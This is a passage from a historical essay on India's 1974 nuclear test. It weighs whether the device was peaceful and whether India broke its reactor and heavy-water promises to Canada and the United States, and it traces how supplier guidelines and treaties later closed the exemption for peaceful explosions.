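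India's 1974 device was a first experiment, of the kind a programme would need whether it aimed to develop explosives for mining or warheads for missiles. All its energy came from fission, so it produced about as much radioactive debris for its yield as a nuclear explosive can, which made it poorly suited to peaceful use. It also had none of the equipment needed to deliver it as a weapon.

Even if India had built a cleaner device, plainly meant for digging, outsiders would have had little reason for comfort. Cleaner devices rely on fusion, which needs a fission explosion to set it off, so a team that can build one can already build a fission device. The features that mark a civilian design are inside the device, where the owner will not let anyone look, and an inspector who did look would learn how to build one. From a distance, other governments could measure the ground shock and the size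 of the crater, but these depend on yield, depth and rock, not on what the device is for.

A state can add most of the military features after a test. Chidambaram said that the 1998 device, which he called clearly a weapon, differed from the 1974 one in its "delivery system and package". Engineers can work on a casing and a fuse in an ordinary workshop, without another nuclear explosion that would reveal the work. The weight of the 1974 device would not have been an obstacle, because India had about 40 Canberra bombers that could each carry 5,000 pounds, though a bomb also has to fit the aircraft and fire at the right height.

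An inspector at Pokhran would have learned something about India's intentions from finding a bomb casing, but almost nothing from not finding one.

### What the evidence shows about purpose

Indian officials described the test as peaceful from the first morning, when All India Radio announced an explosion "for peaceful purposes". At ten o'clock the foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, called in David Schneider, the deputy head of the American embassy. According to *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, Schneider's report of the meeting, Singh said the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep India abreast of the technology for mining and earth-moving. He added that India remained absolutely opposed to military use and could not afford it anyway. Schneider answered that his government did not believe anyone could distinguish peaceful nuclear explosions from military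 ones.

India had made this claim before the test. According to the State Department's 1972 *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, Gandhi said in July of that year that India was investigating peaceful explosions and would not develop weapons. This consistency is some evidence that the claim was sincere, but officials would have needed to make it whether or not it was true. Abraham and Ramana give two reasons for the label. India had built its reputation abroad on Jawaharlal Nehru's opposition to nuclear weapons, and it had promised its suppliers that the reactor and its products would serve only peaceful purposes. American analysts wrote in October 1965 that India might present any underground test as peaceful, and they predicted the same in August 1972.

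The army's part in the test is sometimes cited as a sign of military intent, but it is weak evidence, because a peaceful test could also have used the army's engineers, desert land and ability to keep a secret. By Abraham and Ramana's account, only a few senior civil servants and scientists knew of the plan, which would be unusual for a weapons project meant for the armed forces. On the other hand, the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi wrote in *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions* (1974), a cable sent twelve days after the test, that it believed the military had argued strongly for devices with more than one use and that Gandhi had agreed or soon would. The embassy cited no source for this.

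Hafeez (2024), in *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*, points out that India never even tried to use a nuclear explosion for mining or digging, and he treats this as a sign that the civilian purpose was a pretence. It does count against India's claim. Even before the test, the American analysts thought that strictly civilian purposes made "little sense for India". But the Americans also stopped their peaceful explosions at about this time, and the Soviet Union never repeated many of its experiments, so a sincere Indian programme might well have ended the same way. Money was also short. British officials reported in October 1975 that Haksar, by then at the Planning Commission, had refused the scientists the resources for another test and thought India could not afford "a programme of bangs".

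Haksar's refusal blocked a military programme as much as a civilian one. The strongest evidence for India's claim that the test was peaceful is its slow progress towards weapons. India approved a ballistic missile programme only in 1983 and did not test again until 1998. A government that had exploded its first device in order to arm itself would presumably have moved faster. Some of the delay was involuntary, because foreign suppliers turned hostile after 1974 and India had trouble buying nuclear materials. These difficulties could explain a slow weapons programme better than they explain why India had not decided to have one.

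Ramanna, who ran the project, told the Press Trust of India on 10 October 1997, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now". He added that it "was not all that peaceful". Hafeez calls this a confession that the blast was a weapons test, and few witnesses could be better placed than Ramanna. But he explained himself by saying that a gun is a gun whether one shoots at a person or at the ground. That is a claim about the device, and the United States had been making the same argument to India since before the test. Ramanna did not say that Gandhi had ordered a weapon, and he was speaking 23 years later, when fewer people in India had a reason to keep up the old description.

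On another occasion he said that the scientists had never discussed whether they should make the bomb, only how. He said it was a matter of prestige for them and of showing Western colleagues that Indians could do it too, and that the question of deterrence "came much later".

### Why did India do it?

Even if prestige motivated the scientists, the politicians may have had other reasons, most obviously security. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the United States had sided with Pakistan in its 1971 war with India. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, adds that Gandhi had learned of Pakistan's decision in early 1972 to pursue weapons, and may have wanted to show the great powers that India could do the same.

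Historians disagree about one document that seems to support the case for China as India's motive. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* attributes the document, a 1968 note calling a nuclear stand-off with China essential "as soon as possible", to Haksar, Gandhi's chief aide. It uses this and other archival material to present India as set on a full nuclear force by the end of the 1960s. Joshi, in *Waiting for the Bomb*, thinks Haksar probably did not write the note. He compared it with Haksar's other writings, found many discrepancies, and concluded that it was an unknown author's book manuscript that had ended up among Haksar's papers. He also found that the foreign ministry's leadership had rejected similar proposals, and that the Department of Atomic Energy had argued against a strategic nuclear force in a secret memorandum.

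Joshi's argument is the stronger one. His explanation of how the note got into the files rests on circumstantial evidence, but it fits Haksar's later opposition to the test in 1974 and his refusal to fund another in 1975. Haksar seems unlikely to have written the note, though he may have changed his mind. Joshi's later article, *Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (2021), goes further and argues that between 1964 and 1974 India's leaders gave little weight to the Chinese nuclear threat because they expected the rivalry between the superpowers to deter China for them.

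Other historians look for causes inside India. Perkovich gives domestic politics and the scientists' ambitions more weight than foreign threats. Abraham and Ramana are harsher. They think India's atomic energy officials borrowed the idea of a peaceful explosion from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories to make their own move into weapons design look respectable, after they had failed to generate cheap electricity. On the day of the test, the American embassy thought that Gandhi wanted to lift a gloomy public mood and that India wanted the world to take it seriously.

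Sarkar (2022) argues instead, in *Ploughshares and Swords*, that the programme's leaders wanted "freedom of action" above all, so they chose technology that could serve both civilian and military ends and deliberately left the distinction unclear. The ambiguity helped them resist foreign controls and deflect criticism at home. On this account, it is a mistake to ask whether the device was really for mining or for war, because its sponsors valued the ambiguity itself.

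Sarkar's explanation, that India was keeping its options open, fits the record best. It accounts for the years of preparatory research, the talk of mining with no mine planned, and the long pause after the test. Neither a plain weapons programme nor a plain civilian one would fully explain these. Prestige helps to explain why India went as far as a test, since a country can keep an option open without exploding anything. But Sarkar's explanation would be hard to prove wrong, because almost any behaviour short of building an arsenal could count as keeping options open.

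### Why the test surprised Washington

American officials had known for a decade that India could build a device, and in early 1972 they received a series of secret reports that it was about to test one. On 14 January 1972, State Department analysts warned that a determined Indian effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed" because Washington gave the subject such low priority.

Allies gave the Americans conflicting advice. James Lorne Gray, who ran Canada's atomic energy body, knew his Indian counterpart, Homi Sethna, and returned from a visit convinced that Sethna opposed a test and that preparing one would take three or four years. Gray's colleagues thought it would take no more than a year. In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to go ahead and would use the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about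 the decision, but the Americans discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official position.

The main American estimate appeared on 3 August 1972, five weeks before Gandhi's visit to Trombay. The analysts saw a "roughly even" chance that India would conduct a test within several years and call it peaceful. They expected the test to be underground and secret. They thought India could be ready between a few days and a year after deciding to test, and warned that they might get no advance notice from intelligence. They also thought India would probably go on to make a few devices usable as weapons.

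In July 1974, two months after the explosion, the staff of the intelligence community finished a review of what had gone wrong. The reviewers criticised the estimate for "waffling judgments" and argued that its own findings supported odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a decision to test. That seems a little unfair. A shift from 50 to 60 per cent would hardly have changed anyone's policy, and the fact that India tested doesn't show that even odds were wrong. After the test, the embassy in New Delhi thought the estimate looked very good in retrospect, and it did look good on the form the test took.

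The larger failure came after the estimate, when the analysts stopped looking and reporting on the subject fell away. This lasted from October 1972 to May 1974, the same 20 months in which Ramanna's team was preparing the test. In spring 1973 John Pinajian, the American Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative in India, noticed that Ramanna kept refusing him access to Trombay for an experiment that the Indian commission had approved. He told the consulate in Bombay that India "may well have decided" to test. When he got in a month later, the people responsible for experimental work were absent. Secretary of State William Rogers asked for more information, but the reviewers found no proper follow-up. In January 1974 the embassy judged an early test less likely than in previous years because of India's economic troubles.

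The reviewers found that each group of analysts had assumed another group was responsible for hard evidence about Indian intentions. Nobody had asked the photographic interpreters to examine satellite pictures that the analysts had requested. The White House, occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, had never pressed for an answer. In July 1972 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had commissioned a study of a possible Indian test, but he did not act on the response when it reached him in September.

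The agencies had also focused more on what India could do, which they judged well, than on what it meant to do. Its intentions were harder to discover because they lay with Gandhi and a small circle around her. After the explosion, American analysts made the opposite mistake. In August 1974 they thought India would probably start a covert programme to make a few weapons, although its government was still years from any such decision. A further review in October 1976 found that the 1974 recommendations had had little effect, and that the officials who set intelligence-collection priorities were still unsure how much American leaders cared about the spread of nuclear weapons.

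## Did the test break India's promises to Canada and the United States?

India had promised Canada that it would use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it had made the United States a similar promise about the heavy water inside. Neither promise mentioned explosions. Before the test, both suppliers held that any nuclear explosion amounted to a weapons test, but India did not accept this. No court ruled on who was right. On the evidence, India broke no rule that it had clearly accepted, but the test is hard to reconcile with what it promised Canada.

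### What India promised

Canada offered the reactor in March 1955 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for Asia. According to Rubinoff (2002), in *Canada's Re-engagement with India*, India was reluctant but Canada was insistent, and the Canadian cabinet approved the offer with little discussion. The Canadian government wanted to strengthen its partnership with India, pre-empt the Soviet Union and show off Canadian engineering. It also assumed, naively in Rubinoff's view, that shared opposition to nuclear weapons would lead the two countries to similar policies.

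Canada and India signed their agreement on the reactor on 28 April 1956. Canada paid for the design, manufacture and supervision of construction, and India provided the site, labour and local materials. Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the terms as requiring India to use the reactor "for peaceful purposes only". The promise also covered what the reactor made, which matters here because it made plutonium. In the August 1972 estimate attached to Sisco's memorandum, American intelligence analysts described it as a promise about "the reactor and its products" and called this written promise the only safeguard on the reactor.

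The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water for CIRUS under a separate contract. India could use the water only on its own territory, "in connection with research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", and had to keep it rather than resell it. These terms do not mention anything the reactor produces. The United States held that they still covered the plutonium from CIRUS and any further plutonium that India made from it. That is a fair inference, since CIRUS could not have made plutonium without the water, but India had not explicitly agreed to it.

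American officials later gave different years for the signing of this contract. A telegram that quotes the contract (State Department, 1970) dates it to 16 March 1960, and several later papers repeat that year. A legal annex to Sisco's memorandum, written by officials who reviewed India's agreements in 1972, dates it to 16 March 1956. Somebody probably miscopied the year, since the day and month are the same.

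The earlier date is very probably right. Minutes of the American Atomic Energy Commission record a decision to release material for India's research reactor programme, on condition that it stay under Indian jurisdiction. Lewis Strauss attended the meeting, so it probably took place before he left the commission in 1958. The minutes may concern some other material, but in April 1960 an American official scolded a Canadian diplomat at length for supplying CIRUS on weak terms. He would hardly have done so if his own government had sold heavy water for the same reactor six weeks earlier on nothing more than a promise.

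### Why Canada had so little power to check

The scolding was about a secret letter of 6 February 1960 from the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi to Nehru. The State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a record of two conversations in Washington, describes its contents. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements for the reactor. India would use the Canadian material, and any plutonium that came from it, only for peaceful purposes. But India would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. If Canada asked, the two countries would carry out an audit and write the report together.

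The audit covered only plutonium from Canadian fuel, and the letter conceded that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made from Indian fuel in the same reactor. To get around this, India could offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price.

Harry Williamson, the Canadian diplomat, let the American official read the letter but not keep a copy. The American told him the letter meant Canada had no safeguards. Williamson said off the record that he completely disagreed with the terms. He explained that Lorne Gray, the head of Canada's atomic energy company, had negotiated the initial agreement with Bhabha, and that Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. Bhabha had even wanted to keep the agreement from his own government.

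Three days later Williamson offered a defence. He said Canada and India had negotiated their original agreement in 1956, before safeguards were getting much emphasis, so Canada could not insist on them in a supplement. If Canada had refused to go on, he argued, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it with Indian fuel, and a failure would have hurt Canada's reputation. The American replied that when his government found it had left safeguards out of an agreement, it tried to put them into the next contract.

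The 1960 letter did not cover plutonium made from Indian uranium. According to the American estimate, CIRUS was running on uranium mined in India by 1972. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) attributes half of the first fuel load to the United States, but the 1960 letter provided for Canadian and Indian fuel. If the plutonium for the 1974 device came from Indian uranium, Canada's complaint has to rest on the 1956 promise about the reactor.

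### What inspections added elsewhere

CIRUS came with a peaceful-use pledge, a recipient's promise to use supplied technology only for peaceful purposes. Such a pledge may or may not come with inspections. India accepted both a pledge and inspections for its two nuclear power stations built with help from foreign governments, at Tarapur and in Rajasthan.

| | CIRUS | Tarapur | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|---|
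| Supplier | Canada, with American heavy water | United States | Canada, with some American heavy water |
| Agreement | 1956 | August 1963 | December 1963 |
| Pledge | "for peaceful purposes only" | "solely for peaceful purposes", and not for any "military purpose" | "only for peaceful purposes" |
| Inspections | None required; joint audit of Canadian fuel if Canada asked | American, then IAEA from 1971 | Canadian, then IAEA from 1971 |

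The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974) sets out the Rajasthan terms in full. Canada's representatives could enter any part of the station and any other place where India stored or used its fuel or plutonium. They could question staff, read the records, and measure and sample the material. They could inspect plutonium stored elsewhere once a year for a few kilograms, more often for larger amounts, and at any time for more than 60 kilograms. India could ask to remove small quantities of material from safeguards for research or processing, but no more than one kilogram of plutonium at a time, well short of the five to eight that a simple device needs. India had the same rights at Canada's Douglas Point reactor in Ontario, which may have made the arrangement easier for India to accept.

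The United States had also grown more careful about heavy water. It had accepted a promise for CIRUS, but it let India use American heavy water at Rajasthan only if inspectors could track the plutonium made with it and any further plutonium made from that.

Inspections would not have settled what "peaceful" meant. The pledges for Rajasthan and CIRUS both left the word undefined, and even for Tarapur the United States had to argue that the terms ruled out explosives, because they did not mention them. But an inspector would have noticed several kilograms of plutonium leaving a store, so the argument over the word would have started before the explosion. At Rajasthan, the IAEA's board could also have considered the dispute. If it found that India had not complied, it could call for a remedy and then use the penalties in the agency's statute. For CIRUS, there was no such body, only two governments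 that disagreed.

So it is not surprising that the plutonium came from CIRUS. According to the legal annex of 1972, any plutonium India used from an American-assisted reactor would probably come from there, because the other stations were under inspection. The intelligence estimate of that August was that India had enough plutonium for 10 to 12 bombs and was producing enough for about two more a year. Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought that year that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

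### The argument before the test

The Indian news site Firstpost, citing documents published by the National Security Archive, reports that a visit to CIRUS in June 1968 worried Canadian inspectors. They were presumably there under the joint-audit clause. Canadian experts told American diplomats that data on the irradiation of reactor fuel suggested India was moving towards a nuclear device. Short irradiation would have pointed to weapons-grade plutonium.

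By September 1970 officials in Washington thought that remarks by Gandhi and Sarabhai leaned strongly towards peaceful explosives, though they could not tell whether India had gone beyond early studies. Pakistan feared a test and was considering a United Nations resolution against such work by any non-nuclear-weapon state. The State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi whether the Indians understood how the United States interpreted the supply agreements. Canadian officials later recalled that at about the same time India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production, which they called a "blackout" (US Embassy Canada, *India's Nuclear Intentions*, 1972).

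On 16 November 1970, the Americans gave the Indian Atomic Energy Commission an aide-memoire, a diplomatic note that records a government's position. In it, they repeated their argument from the NPT talks that peaceful and military explosives use the same technology, and concluded that developing peaceful explosives was "tantamount to the development of nuclear weapons". They therefore considered that using CIRUS plutonium in a peaceful explosive for any purpose would go against the heavy-water contract. They added that any other position would be inconsistent with American obligations under the NPT and the Atomic Energy Act.

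India did not accept this. Its representatives held that using a nuclear explosive to build a canal or reservoir would not violate a commitment to peaceful purposes. The National Security Archive summarises India's position as a claim to freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosives. In August 1972 the American estimate still recorded that the two sides did not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant.

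Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, also wrote to Gandhi before the test. Rubinoff describes the letter as a warning about the consequences of developing nuclear weapons. In Firstpost's account, Trudeau warned that Canada would pull out of the civil nuclear programme if India tested a nuclear device. The difference matters because India could answer a warning about weapons by saying, as it always did, that it had no intention of making any, but could not answer a warning about any nuclear device that way. Either way, India can have had little doubt about Canada's view, which the American analysts described as the same as their own.

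According to the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Intentions* (1972), David Schneider, then the department's desk officer for India, told a Canadian diplomat in March 1972 that Washington might issue a strong statement if India conducted a test, but that punishment would depend on whether the test had "violated existing agreements". Two weeks later the Canadians told him that they had no evidence of a planned test and that India could not prepare one without giving some sign of it.

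### The case that India kept its promises

India's best argument is the plain wording of its promises. A promise to use something for peaceful purposes is a rule about purpose, and digging a reservoir is a peaceful purpose. The United States had been carrying out nuclear explosions for such purposes for years and called them peaceful. It even used the phrase "peaceful nuclear explosive devices" in the note in which it told India that these explosions could not count as peaceful use.

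Article V of the NPT supports India's case in the same limited way. India was outside the treaty, but the article shows that in 1968 the United States, Canada and most other governments thought a nuclear explosion could have a peaceful application. The treaty also bans "other nuclear explosive devices" by name, which would hardly have been necessary if everyone had already understood peaceful use to exclude explosions.

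That point is weaker than it looks. The same treaty offered states the benefits but withheld the devices from them, which fits the American claim that a peaceful use does not make the device harmless. Negotiators also often spell out what they think is already clear, to prevent this kind of dispute.

India can also argue that the Americans tried to change the bargain after making it, since the aide-memoire came fourteen years after the heavy-water contract. The American programme of peaceful explosions did not yet exist when the contract was signed, so probably neither side had considered whether the contract allowed them. The aide-memoire relied on the NPT and the Atomic Energy Act, and both were weak grounds to use against India. American officials conceded in 1972, in another annex to Sisco's memorandum, that because India was outside the NPT, American undertakings under the treaty could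 not alter American obligations to India. The Atomic Energy Act defines a weapon by its purpose, which fits India's reading better than Washington's.

The suppliers' next agreements weaken their position further. Ten weeks after the aide-memoire, the United States signed the agreement that handed the Tarapur inspections to the IAEA. In September 1971 Canada signed the equivalent agreement for Rajasthan, in which India again promised to use nuclear material "only for peaceful purposes", with no definition and no mention of explosives. By then all the parties knew that India read those words differently from its suppliers. Canada may have decided that inspections mattered more than settling what the words meant, and it may have been right. But it passed up an obvious chance to write its reading into a text that India would have to sign or refuse.

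According to an opinion article in The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, India's government maintained after the test that it had violated no agreement with Canada. Some outsiders agree, including Rubinoff, a Canadian political scientist with no evident wish to defend India. He writes that New Delhi "had broken no agreement with Ottawa", but gives no argument for this.

### The case that India broke them

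Canada and the United States had told India years before the test how they interpreted its promises. India kept running the reactor with their equipment and heavy water and accepting their help elsewhere. On this view, a recipient that knows what the supplier means by a word and dislikes that meaning should either negotiate or return the goods.

This argument is only moderately strong, because the suppliers also knew how India read the promises and kept supplying the country. Each side acted as if its own reading governed, and neither can easily claim that the other's silence was consent.

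A better argument for the suppliers' reading starts from what the promise was for. Nobody outside India could check the purpose of an explosion. If the pledge permitted any explosion that the Indian government called peaceful, it only stopped India from announcing that it was making weapons, which India was unlikely to do anyway. Canada presumably wanted more than that in exchange for a reactor. Lawyers generally prefer a reading that gives a promise some effect over one that leaves it nearly empty, which favours the suppliers' reading. Under that reading, the pledge is a device-based rule that applies whatever the explosion's stated purpose, and outsiders can detect a breach with a seismograph.

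An Indian lawyer could answer that Canada accepted a promise it could not check and should not ask an interpreter to strengthen it. That argument is a fair answer to the American complaint about the heavy water, but it is weaker against the Canadian complaint because India promised Canada that the use would be peaceful "only".

India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would serve *only* peaceful purposes. Even on India's own reading, by which only the purpose matters, a partly military purpose would break that promise. India's critics need to show only that one reason for using the plutonium was to be able to build bombs later, not that Gandhi wanted a bomb. If India was keeping its options open, as seems most likely, one of those options was a weapon, and mining for copper was at most one of the purposes. This seems to me the strongest case against India, and it does not depend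 on the aide-memoire. Its weakness is that it requires proof of intention, which the suppliers never had.

### Was India open about it?

On the day of the test, Schneider, by then at the embassy in New Delhi, reviewed Indian officials' past statements in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable to his ambassador, who was in London. Schneider (1974) reported that the officials had said only that studies were under way, and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." In May 1973, for instance, Gandhi had said that India was studying peaceful uses, including the "ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives".

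That was generous, because Schneider did not know that by May 1973 Ramanna's team had been working on the device for months. The word "studying" was literally true but very misleading. Before November 1970, India had also told American officials that it was not planning an explosion. That may well have been true then, but India did not correct the statement when it stopped being true.

India stated its legal position openly, which helps its case because nobody could say that it had pretended to share the suppliers' reading. Its secrecy about the test counts against it a little. The legal annex of 1972 shows that if the United States learned of a test beforehand, it meant to call it a breach, object strongly and threaten "appropriate" action. By hiding the preparations, India avoided having that argument over an actual device while the test could still be stopped. But it also had other reasons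 for secrecy, and no agreement obliged it to announce what it did with CIRUS plutonium.

### Whose heavy water, and what could Washington do?

The American complaint also had a factual gap. Schneider wrote in the cable that the United States had a problem with India if its assumption about the source of the material was correct. Almost everyone accepted that the plutonium came from CIRUS, but it was less clear whether the heavy water then in the reactor was American. Unlike fuel, heavy water is not used up, but some leaks and has to be replaced, and an operator can also drain a reactor and refill it from another source.

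Nearly three months after the test, the question was still open inside the American government. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974), a memorandum of 12 August, the officials responsible for international security wanted to try to clarify the "use, or non-use" of American heavy water in making the plutonium. They saw a compelling political need to raise CIRUS with India. The United States had warned India against doing what it had apparently done, Canada was publicly pointing out that the heavy water was American, and other governments that might want a bomb were watching. The officials thought that letting the matter pass would weaken the principle that Washington was trying to get other countries to accept.

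Even so, they advised waiting. The United States was then seeking assurances from India about Tarapur, and they did not want a quarrel over plutonium India had already produced to complicate talks about plutonium it might produce later. The advice seems sensible, but it also shows that the heavy-water contract had little practical force once India had acted.

The legal annex had given the reason two years earlier. To charge India with a breach, the United States would first have to show that the plutonium came from a reactor it had helped to supply. If it could, the only step under its nuclear agreements likely to have much effect was to stop sending enriched uranium to Tarapur. Unless France or the Soviet Union supplied fuel instead, the station would eventually close and India would lose up to 400 megawatts of electricity. But India might respond by refusing to pay the $15 million it still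 owed for the first load of fuel and to repay the $73 million loan for the reactors. According to the August 1972 estimate, most non-communist governments were unlikely to join in sanctions, and India would probably put up with them if they did.

Washington would also have been withholding fuel from Tarapur, which India was running under inspection as agreed, to punish India for something it had done at another site. The annex treated this as a possible remedy for the breach of a different contract, but it would have threatened the arrangement that worked best. If the United States had cut off the fuel, India would have had less reason to keep admitting inspectors to Tarapur.

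Canada had more co-operation to withdraw than the United States did, and a better legal claim. India's promise to Canada covered the reactor itself, so it applied no matter who had supplied the heavy water or the uranium. Canada suspended nuclear co-operation at once. Mazer, a Canadian legal scholar, concluded that the test had exposed "the inadequacy of moral suasion" (Mazer (1981), in *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology*). Trudeau called the test a betrayal, but the documents cannot prove that, because India had never agreed that peaceful explosions were forbidden. Rubinoff's opposite conclusion, that India broke no agreement, also goes too far, because it assumes that the plutonium served only peaceful purposes. Only India could know whether that was true, and Canada had agreed to that arrangement in 1956 and again in 1960.

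## How did suppliers and treaties close the exception?

Canada was the first supplier to act. On 22 May 1974, four days after the test, its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, suspended shipments of nuclear fuel and equipment to India. The two governments spent two years looking for terms on which to resume, but on 18 May 1976 Canada ended nuclear co-operation altogether.

The penalty affected the Rajasthan power station, which India had opened to inspectors and where the second reactor was still under construction. Indian engineers had to finish that reactor themselves, and it did not start up until 1980. The penalty could not affect CIRUS, which ran on Indian uranium and needed nothing more from Canada. India had relied on foreign technical help to sustain its civilian programme, and it lost much of that help after the test, according to Battle in *India and Pakistan*, a collection of declassified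 American documents.

Hungarian diplomatic papers described by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, did not criticise it afterwards, and replaced part of the supply when Canada stopped providing fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union sold only under safeguards, so India could not use Soviet goods however it liked. But Canada's penalty was much weaker once India could buy from another seller.

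In 1972 the State Department set out three possible responses to an Indian test: a public expression of displeasure, an end to nuclear and space co-operation, or a wide campaign that would also cut economic aid. Its officials warned that if the United States seemed to acquiesce, other states would expect no harsher treatment. When India tested in 1974, the United States stayed close to the mildest option. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought that scolding India in public would not undo the explosion, and the United States kept sending fuel to the Tarapur power station after India confirmed that it would use the material only for the station's needs.

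Pakistan reacted most strongly. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had decided in early 1972 to seek nuclear weapons, so the Indian test did not start Pakistan's programme, though it probably made it more urgent. Although India called the test peaceful, an American assessment of 5 June 1974 in Battle's collection found that it had alarmed Pakistan and set back reconciliation between the two countries. Within weeks some Indians were worrying that Pakistan would seek a bomb and that this would strengthen calls for an Indian one. By the mid-1970s intelligence reports indicated an active Pakistani weapons programme, and in 1983 the State Department wrote of "unambiguous evidence" for it.

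### New words in the supply contracts

Before the test, American diplomats had tried to persuade IAEA members that the word "peaceful" in the agency's agreements already ruled out explosions of any kind. India questioned this, and the disagreement was not resolved. After 1974 the suppliers wrote new wording instead of arguing over the meaning of "peaceful".

Canada closed the exception in December 1974, when it announced that it would export nuclear goods only to customers who gave a binding assurance not to use them to make a nuclear explosive device, whether or not they called the device peaceful.

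A supplier that was careful on its own would lose customers to less careful ones, so the exporters needed a common rule. In 1974 an existing committee of exporters who belonged to the NPT published a "trigger list" of goods that its members would sell only under IAEA safeguards. But France, a major exporter, was outside the NPT. In 1975 the United States therefore brought France together with Britain, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany for meetings in London, at first in secret. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had fifteen members when the IAEA published the group's guidelines in 1978.

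Under the guidelines, a supplier should sell goods on the trigger list only if the recipient's government formally excludes uses that would result in "any nuclear explosive device". The word "any" closes the gap that India had used, because the assurance then covers every nuclear explosive device, whatever its stated purpose.

The suppliers also addressed the problem Canada had faced when it stopped supplying India and the Soviet Union took its place. If a supplier believes that a recipient has broken its undertakings, particularly by exploding a nuclear device, the members are to consult promptly. Until the consultations end, no member should undercut measures that others may take. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

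The guidelines are a common policy that each government carries out through its own export laws, and no court can enforce them. They also did not originally require a customer to open all its nuclear sites to inspection, so a state could buy a safeguarded power station while running an uninspected reactor like CIRUS. At the NPT review conference of 1980, the parties disagreed about whether to demand such "full-scope" safeguards. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), a number of non-aligned states complained that exporters were breaking the treaty's promise of civilian nuclear trade by changing the terms of existing contracts and threatening to cut off supplies to get their way. The complaint about contracts was fair, but it did not apply to the clause on explosives, since the states in the treaty had already given those up. The parties called for full-scope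 safeguards in 1985, and the suppliers made them a condition of sale in 1992.

The American Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. The act requires recipients to guarantee that they will not use American supplies for any nuclear explosive device "or for research on or development of" one. India had said for years that it was only studying peaceful explosions, but such study would breach this guarantee. The guarantee also covers material the recipient produces with those supplies, which the heavy-water contract for CIRUS had only implied. If a non-nuclear-weapon state explodes a device, the United States may demand its goods back, and exports stop unless the president decides otherwise.

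The Act gave existing customers two years to accept full-scope safeguards, and India refused. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American exports, declined to approve two shipments of fuel for Tarapur. Carter used his power under the Act to overrule it. The House of Representatives voted against him, but the Senate upheld the shipments in September by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. Everyone in the dispute agreed on what the law required, so clearer definitions would not have stopped a president who had other reasons to keep India friendly.

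In 1994 Congress also defined a nuclear explosive device, for its sanctions laws, as one designed to release, in an instant, more nuclear energy than the explosion of a pound of TNT. The definition does not refer to the owner's purpose.

### A yield limit for peaceful explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments that actually carried out peaceful explosions, had a different gap to close. In July 1974, six weeks after India's test, they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Their negotiators had produced it in five weeks, in time for a summit, and left peaceful explosions for later. The text would therefore have allowed either side to exceed the limit by describing an explosion as excavation.

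The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to any single peaceful explosion. Several charges fired together, as for a canal, could total up to 1.5 megatons if each stayed within that limit. Distant seismographs could not easily tell the charges in such a group apart, so the treaty let the other side send observers to the site when the total exceeded 150 kilotons.

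In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the two sides did not count the development of explosive devices as a peaceful application, so they had to treat development shots as weapon tests (Schmalberger, 1991, *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Under the same rule, more than half of the Plowshare tests would have lost their peaceful label.

The yield limit barely constrained the Soviet programme, as no Soviet peaceful explosion ever exceeded 140 kilotons. Its value was that peaceful explosions could no longer be bigger than military ones, so neither government could gain yield by labelling a test peaceful. Schmalberger argues that the treaty made a complete test ban harder to reach by giving peaceful explosions a recognised standing. He has a point, since the Soviet Union's wish to keep its programme did complicate the talks that the two superpowers and Britain held between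 1977 and 1980. But without the treaty, the 1974 exemption for peaceful explosions would have stayed open.

The United States then spent years asking for better verification. New protocols in 1990 let inspectors attend any peaceful explosion planned above 35 kilotons. For those above 50 kilotons, the other side could also measure the yield using cables buried near the charge. The shock wave crushes the cables, and the speed at which it does so reveals the yield. Both treaties came into force that December, but no inspections of peaceful explosions took place under the protocols because the Soviet Union had carried out its last one in September 1988.

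### Argentina and Brazil give up their claim

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from the region. But Article 18 allows the parties to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, "including explosions which involve devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons". These explosions must comply with the rest of the treaty, particularly Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has "characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes".

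Argentina and Brazil declared that Article 18 entitled them to build and explode their own devices. Mexico, which had led the negotiations, and the United States replied that all existing nuclear explosives were suitable for use in war, so Article 5 would cover any such device until someone developed one that was unsuitable.

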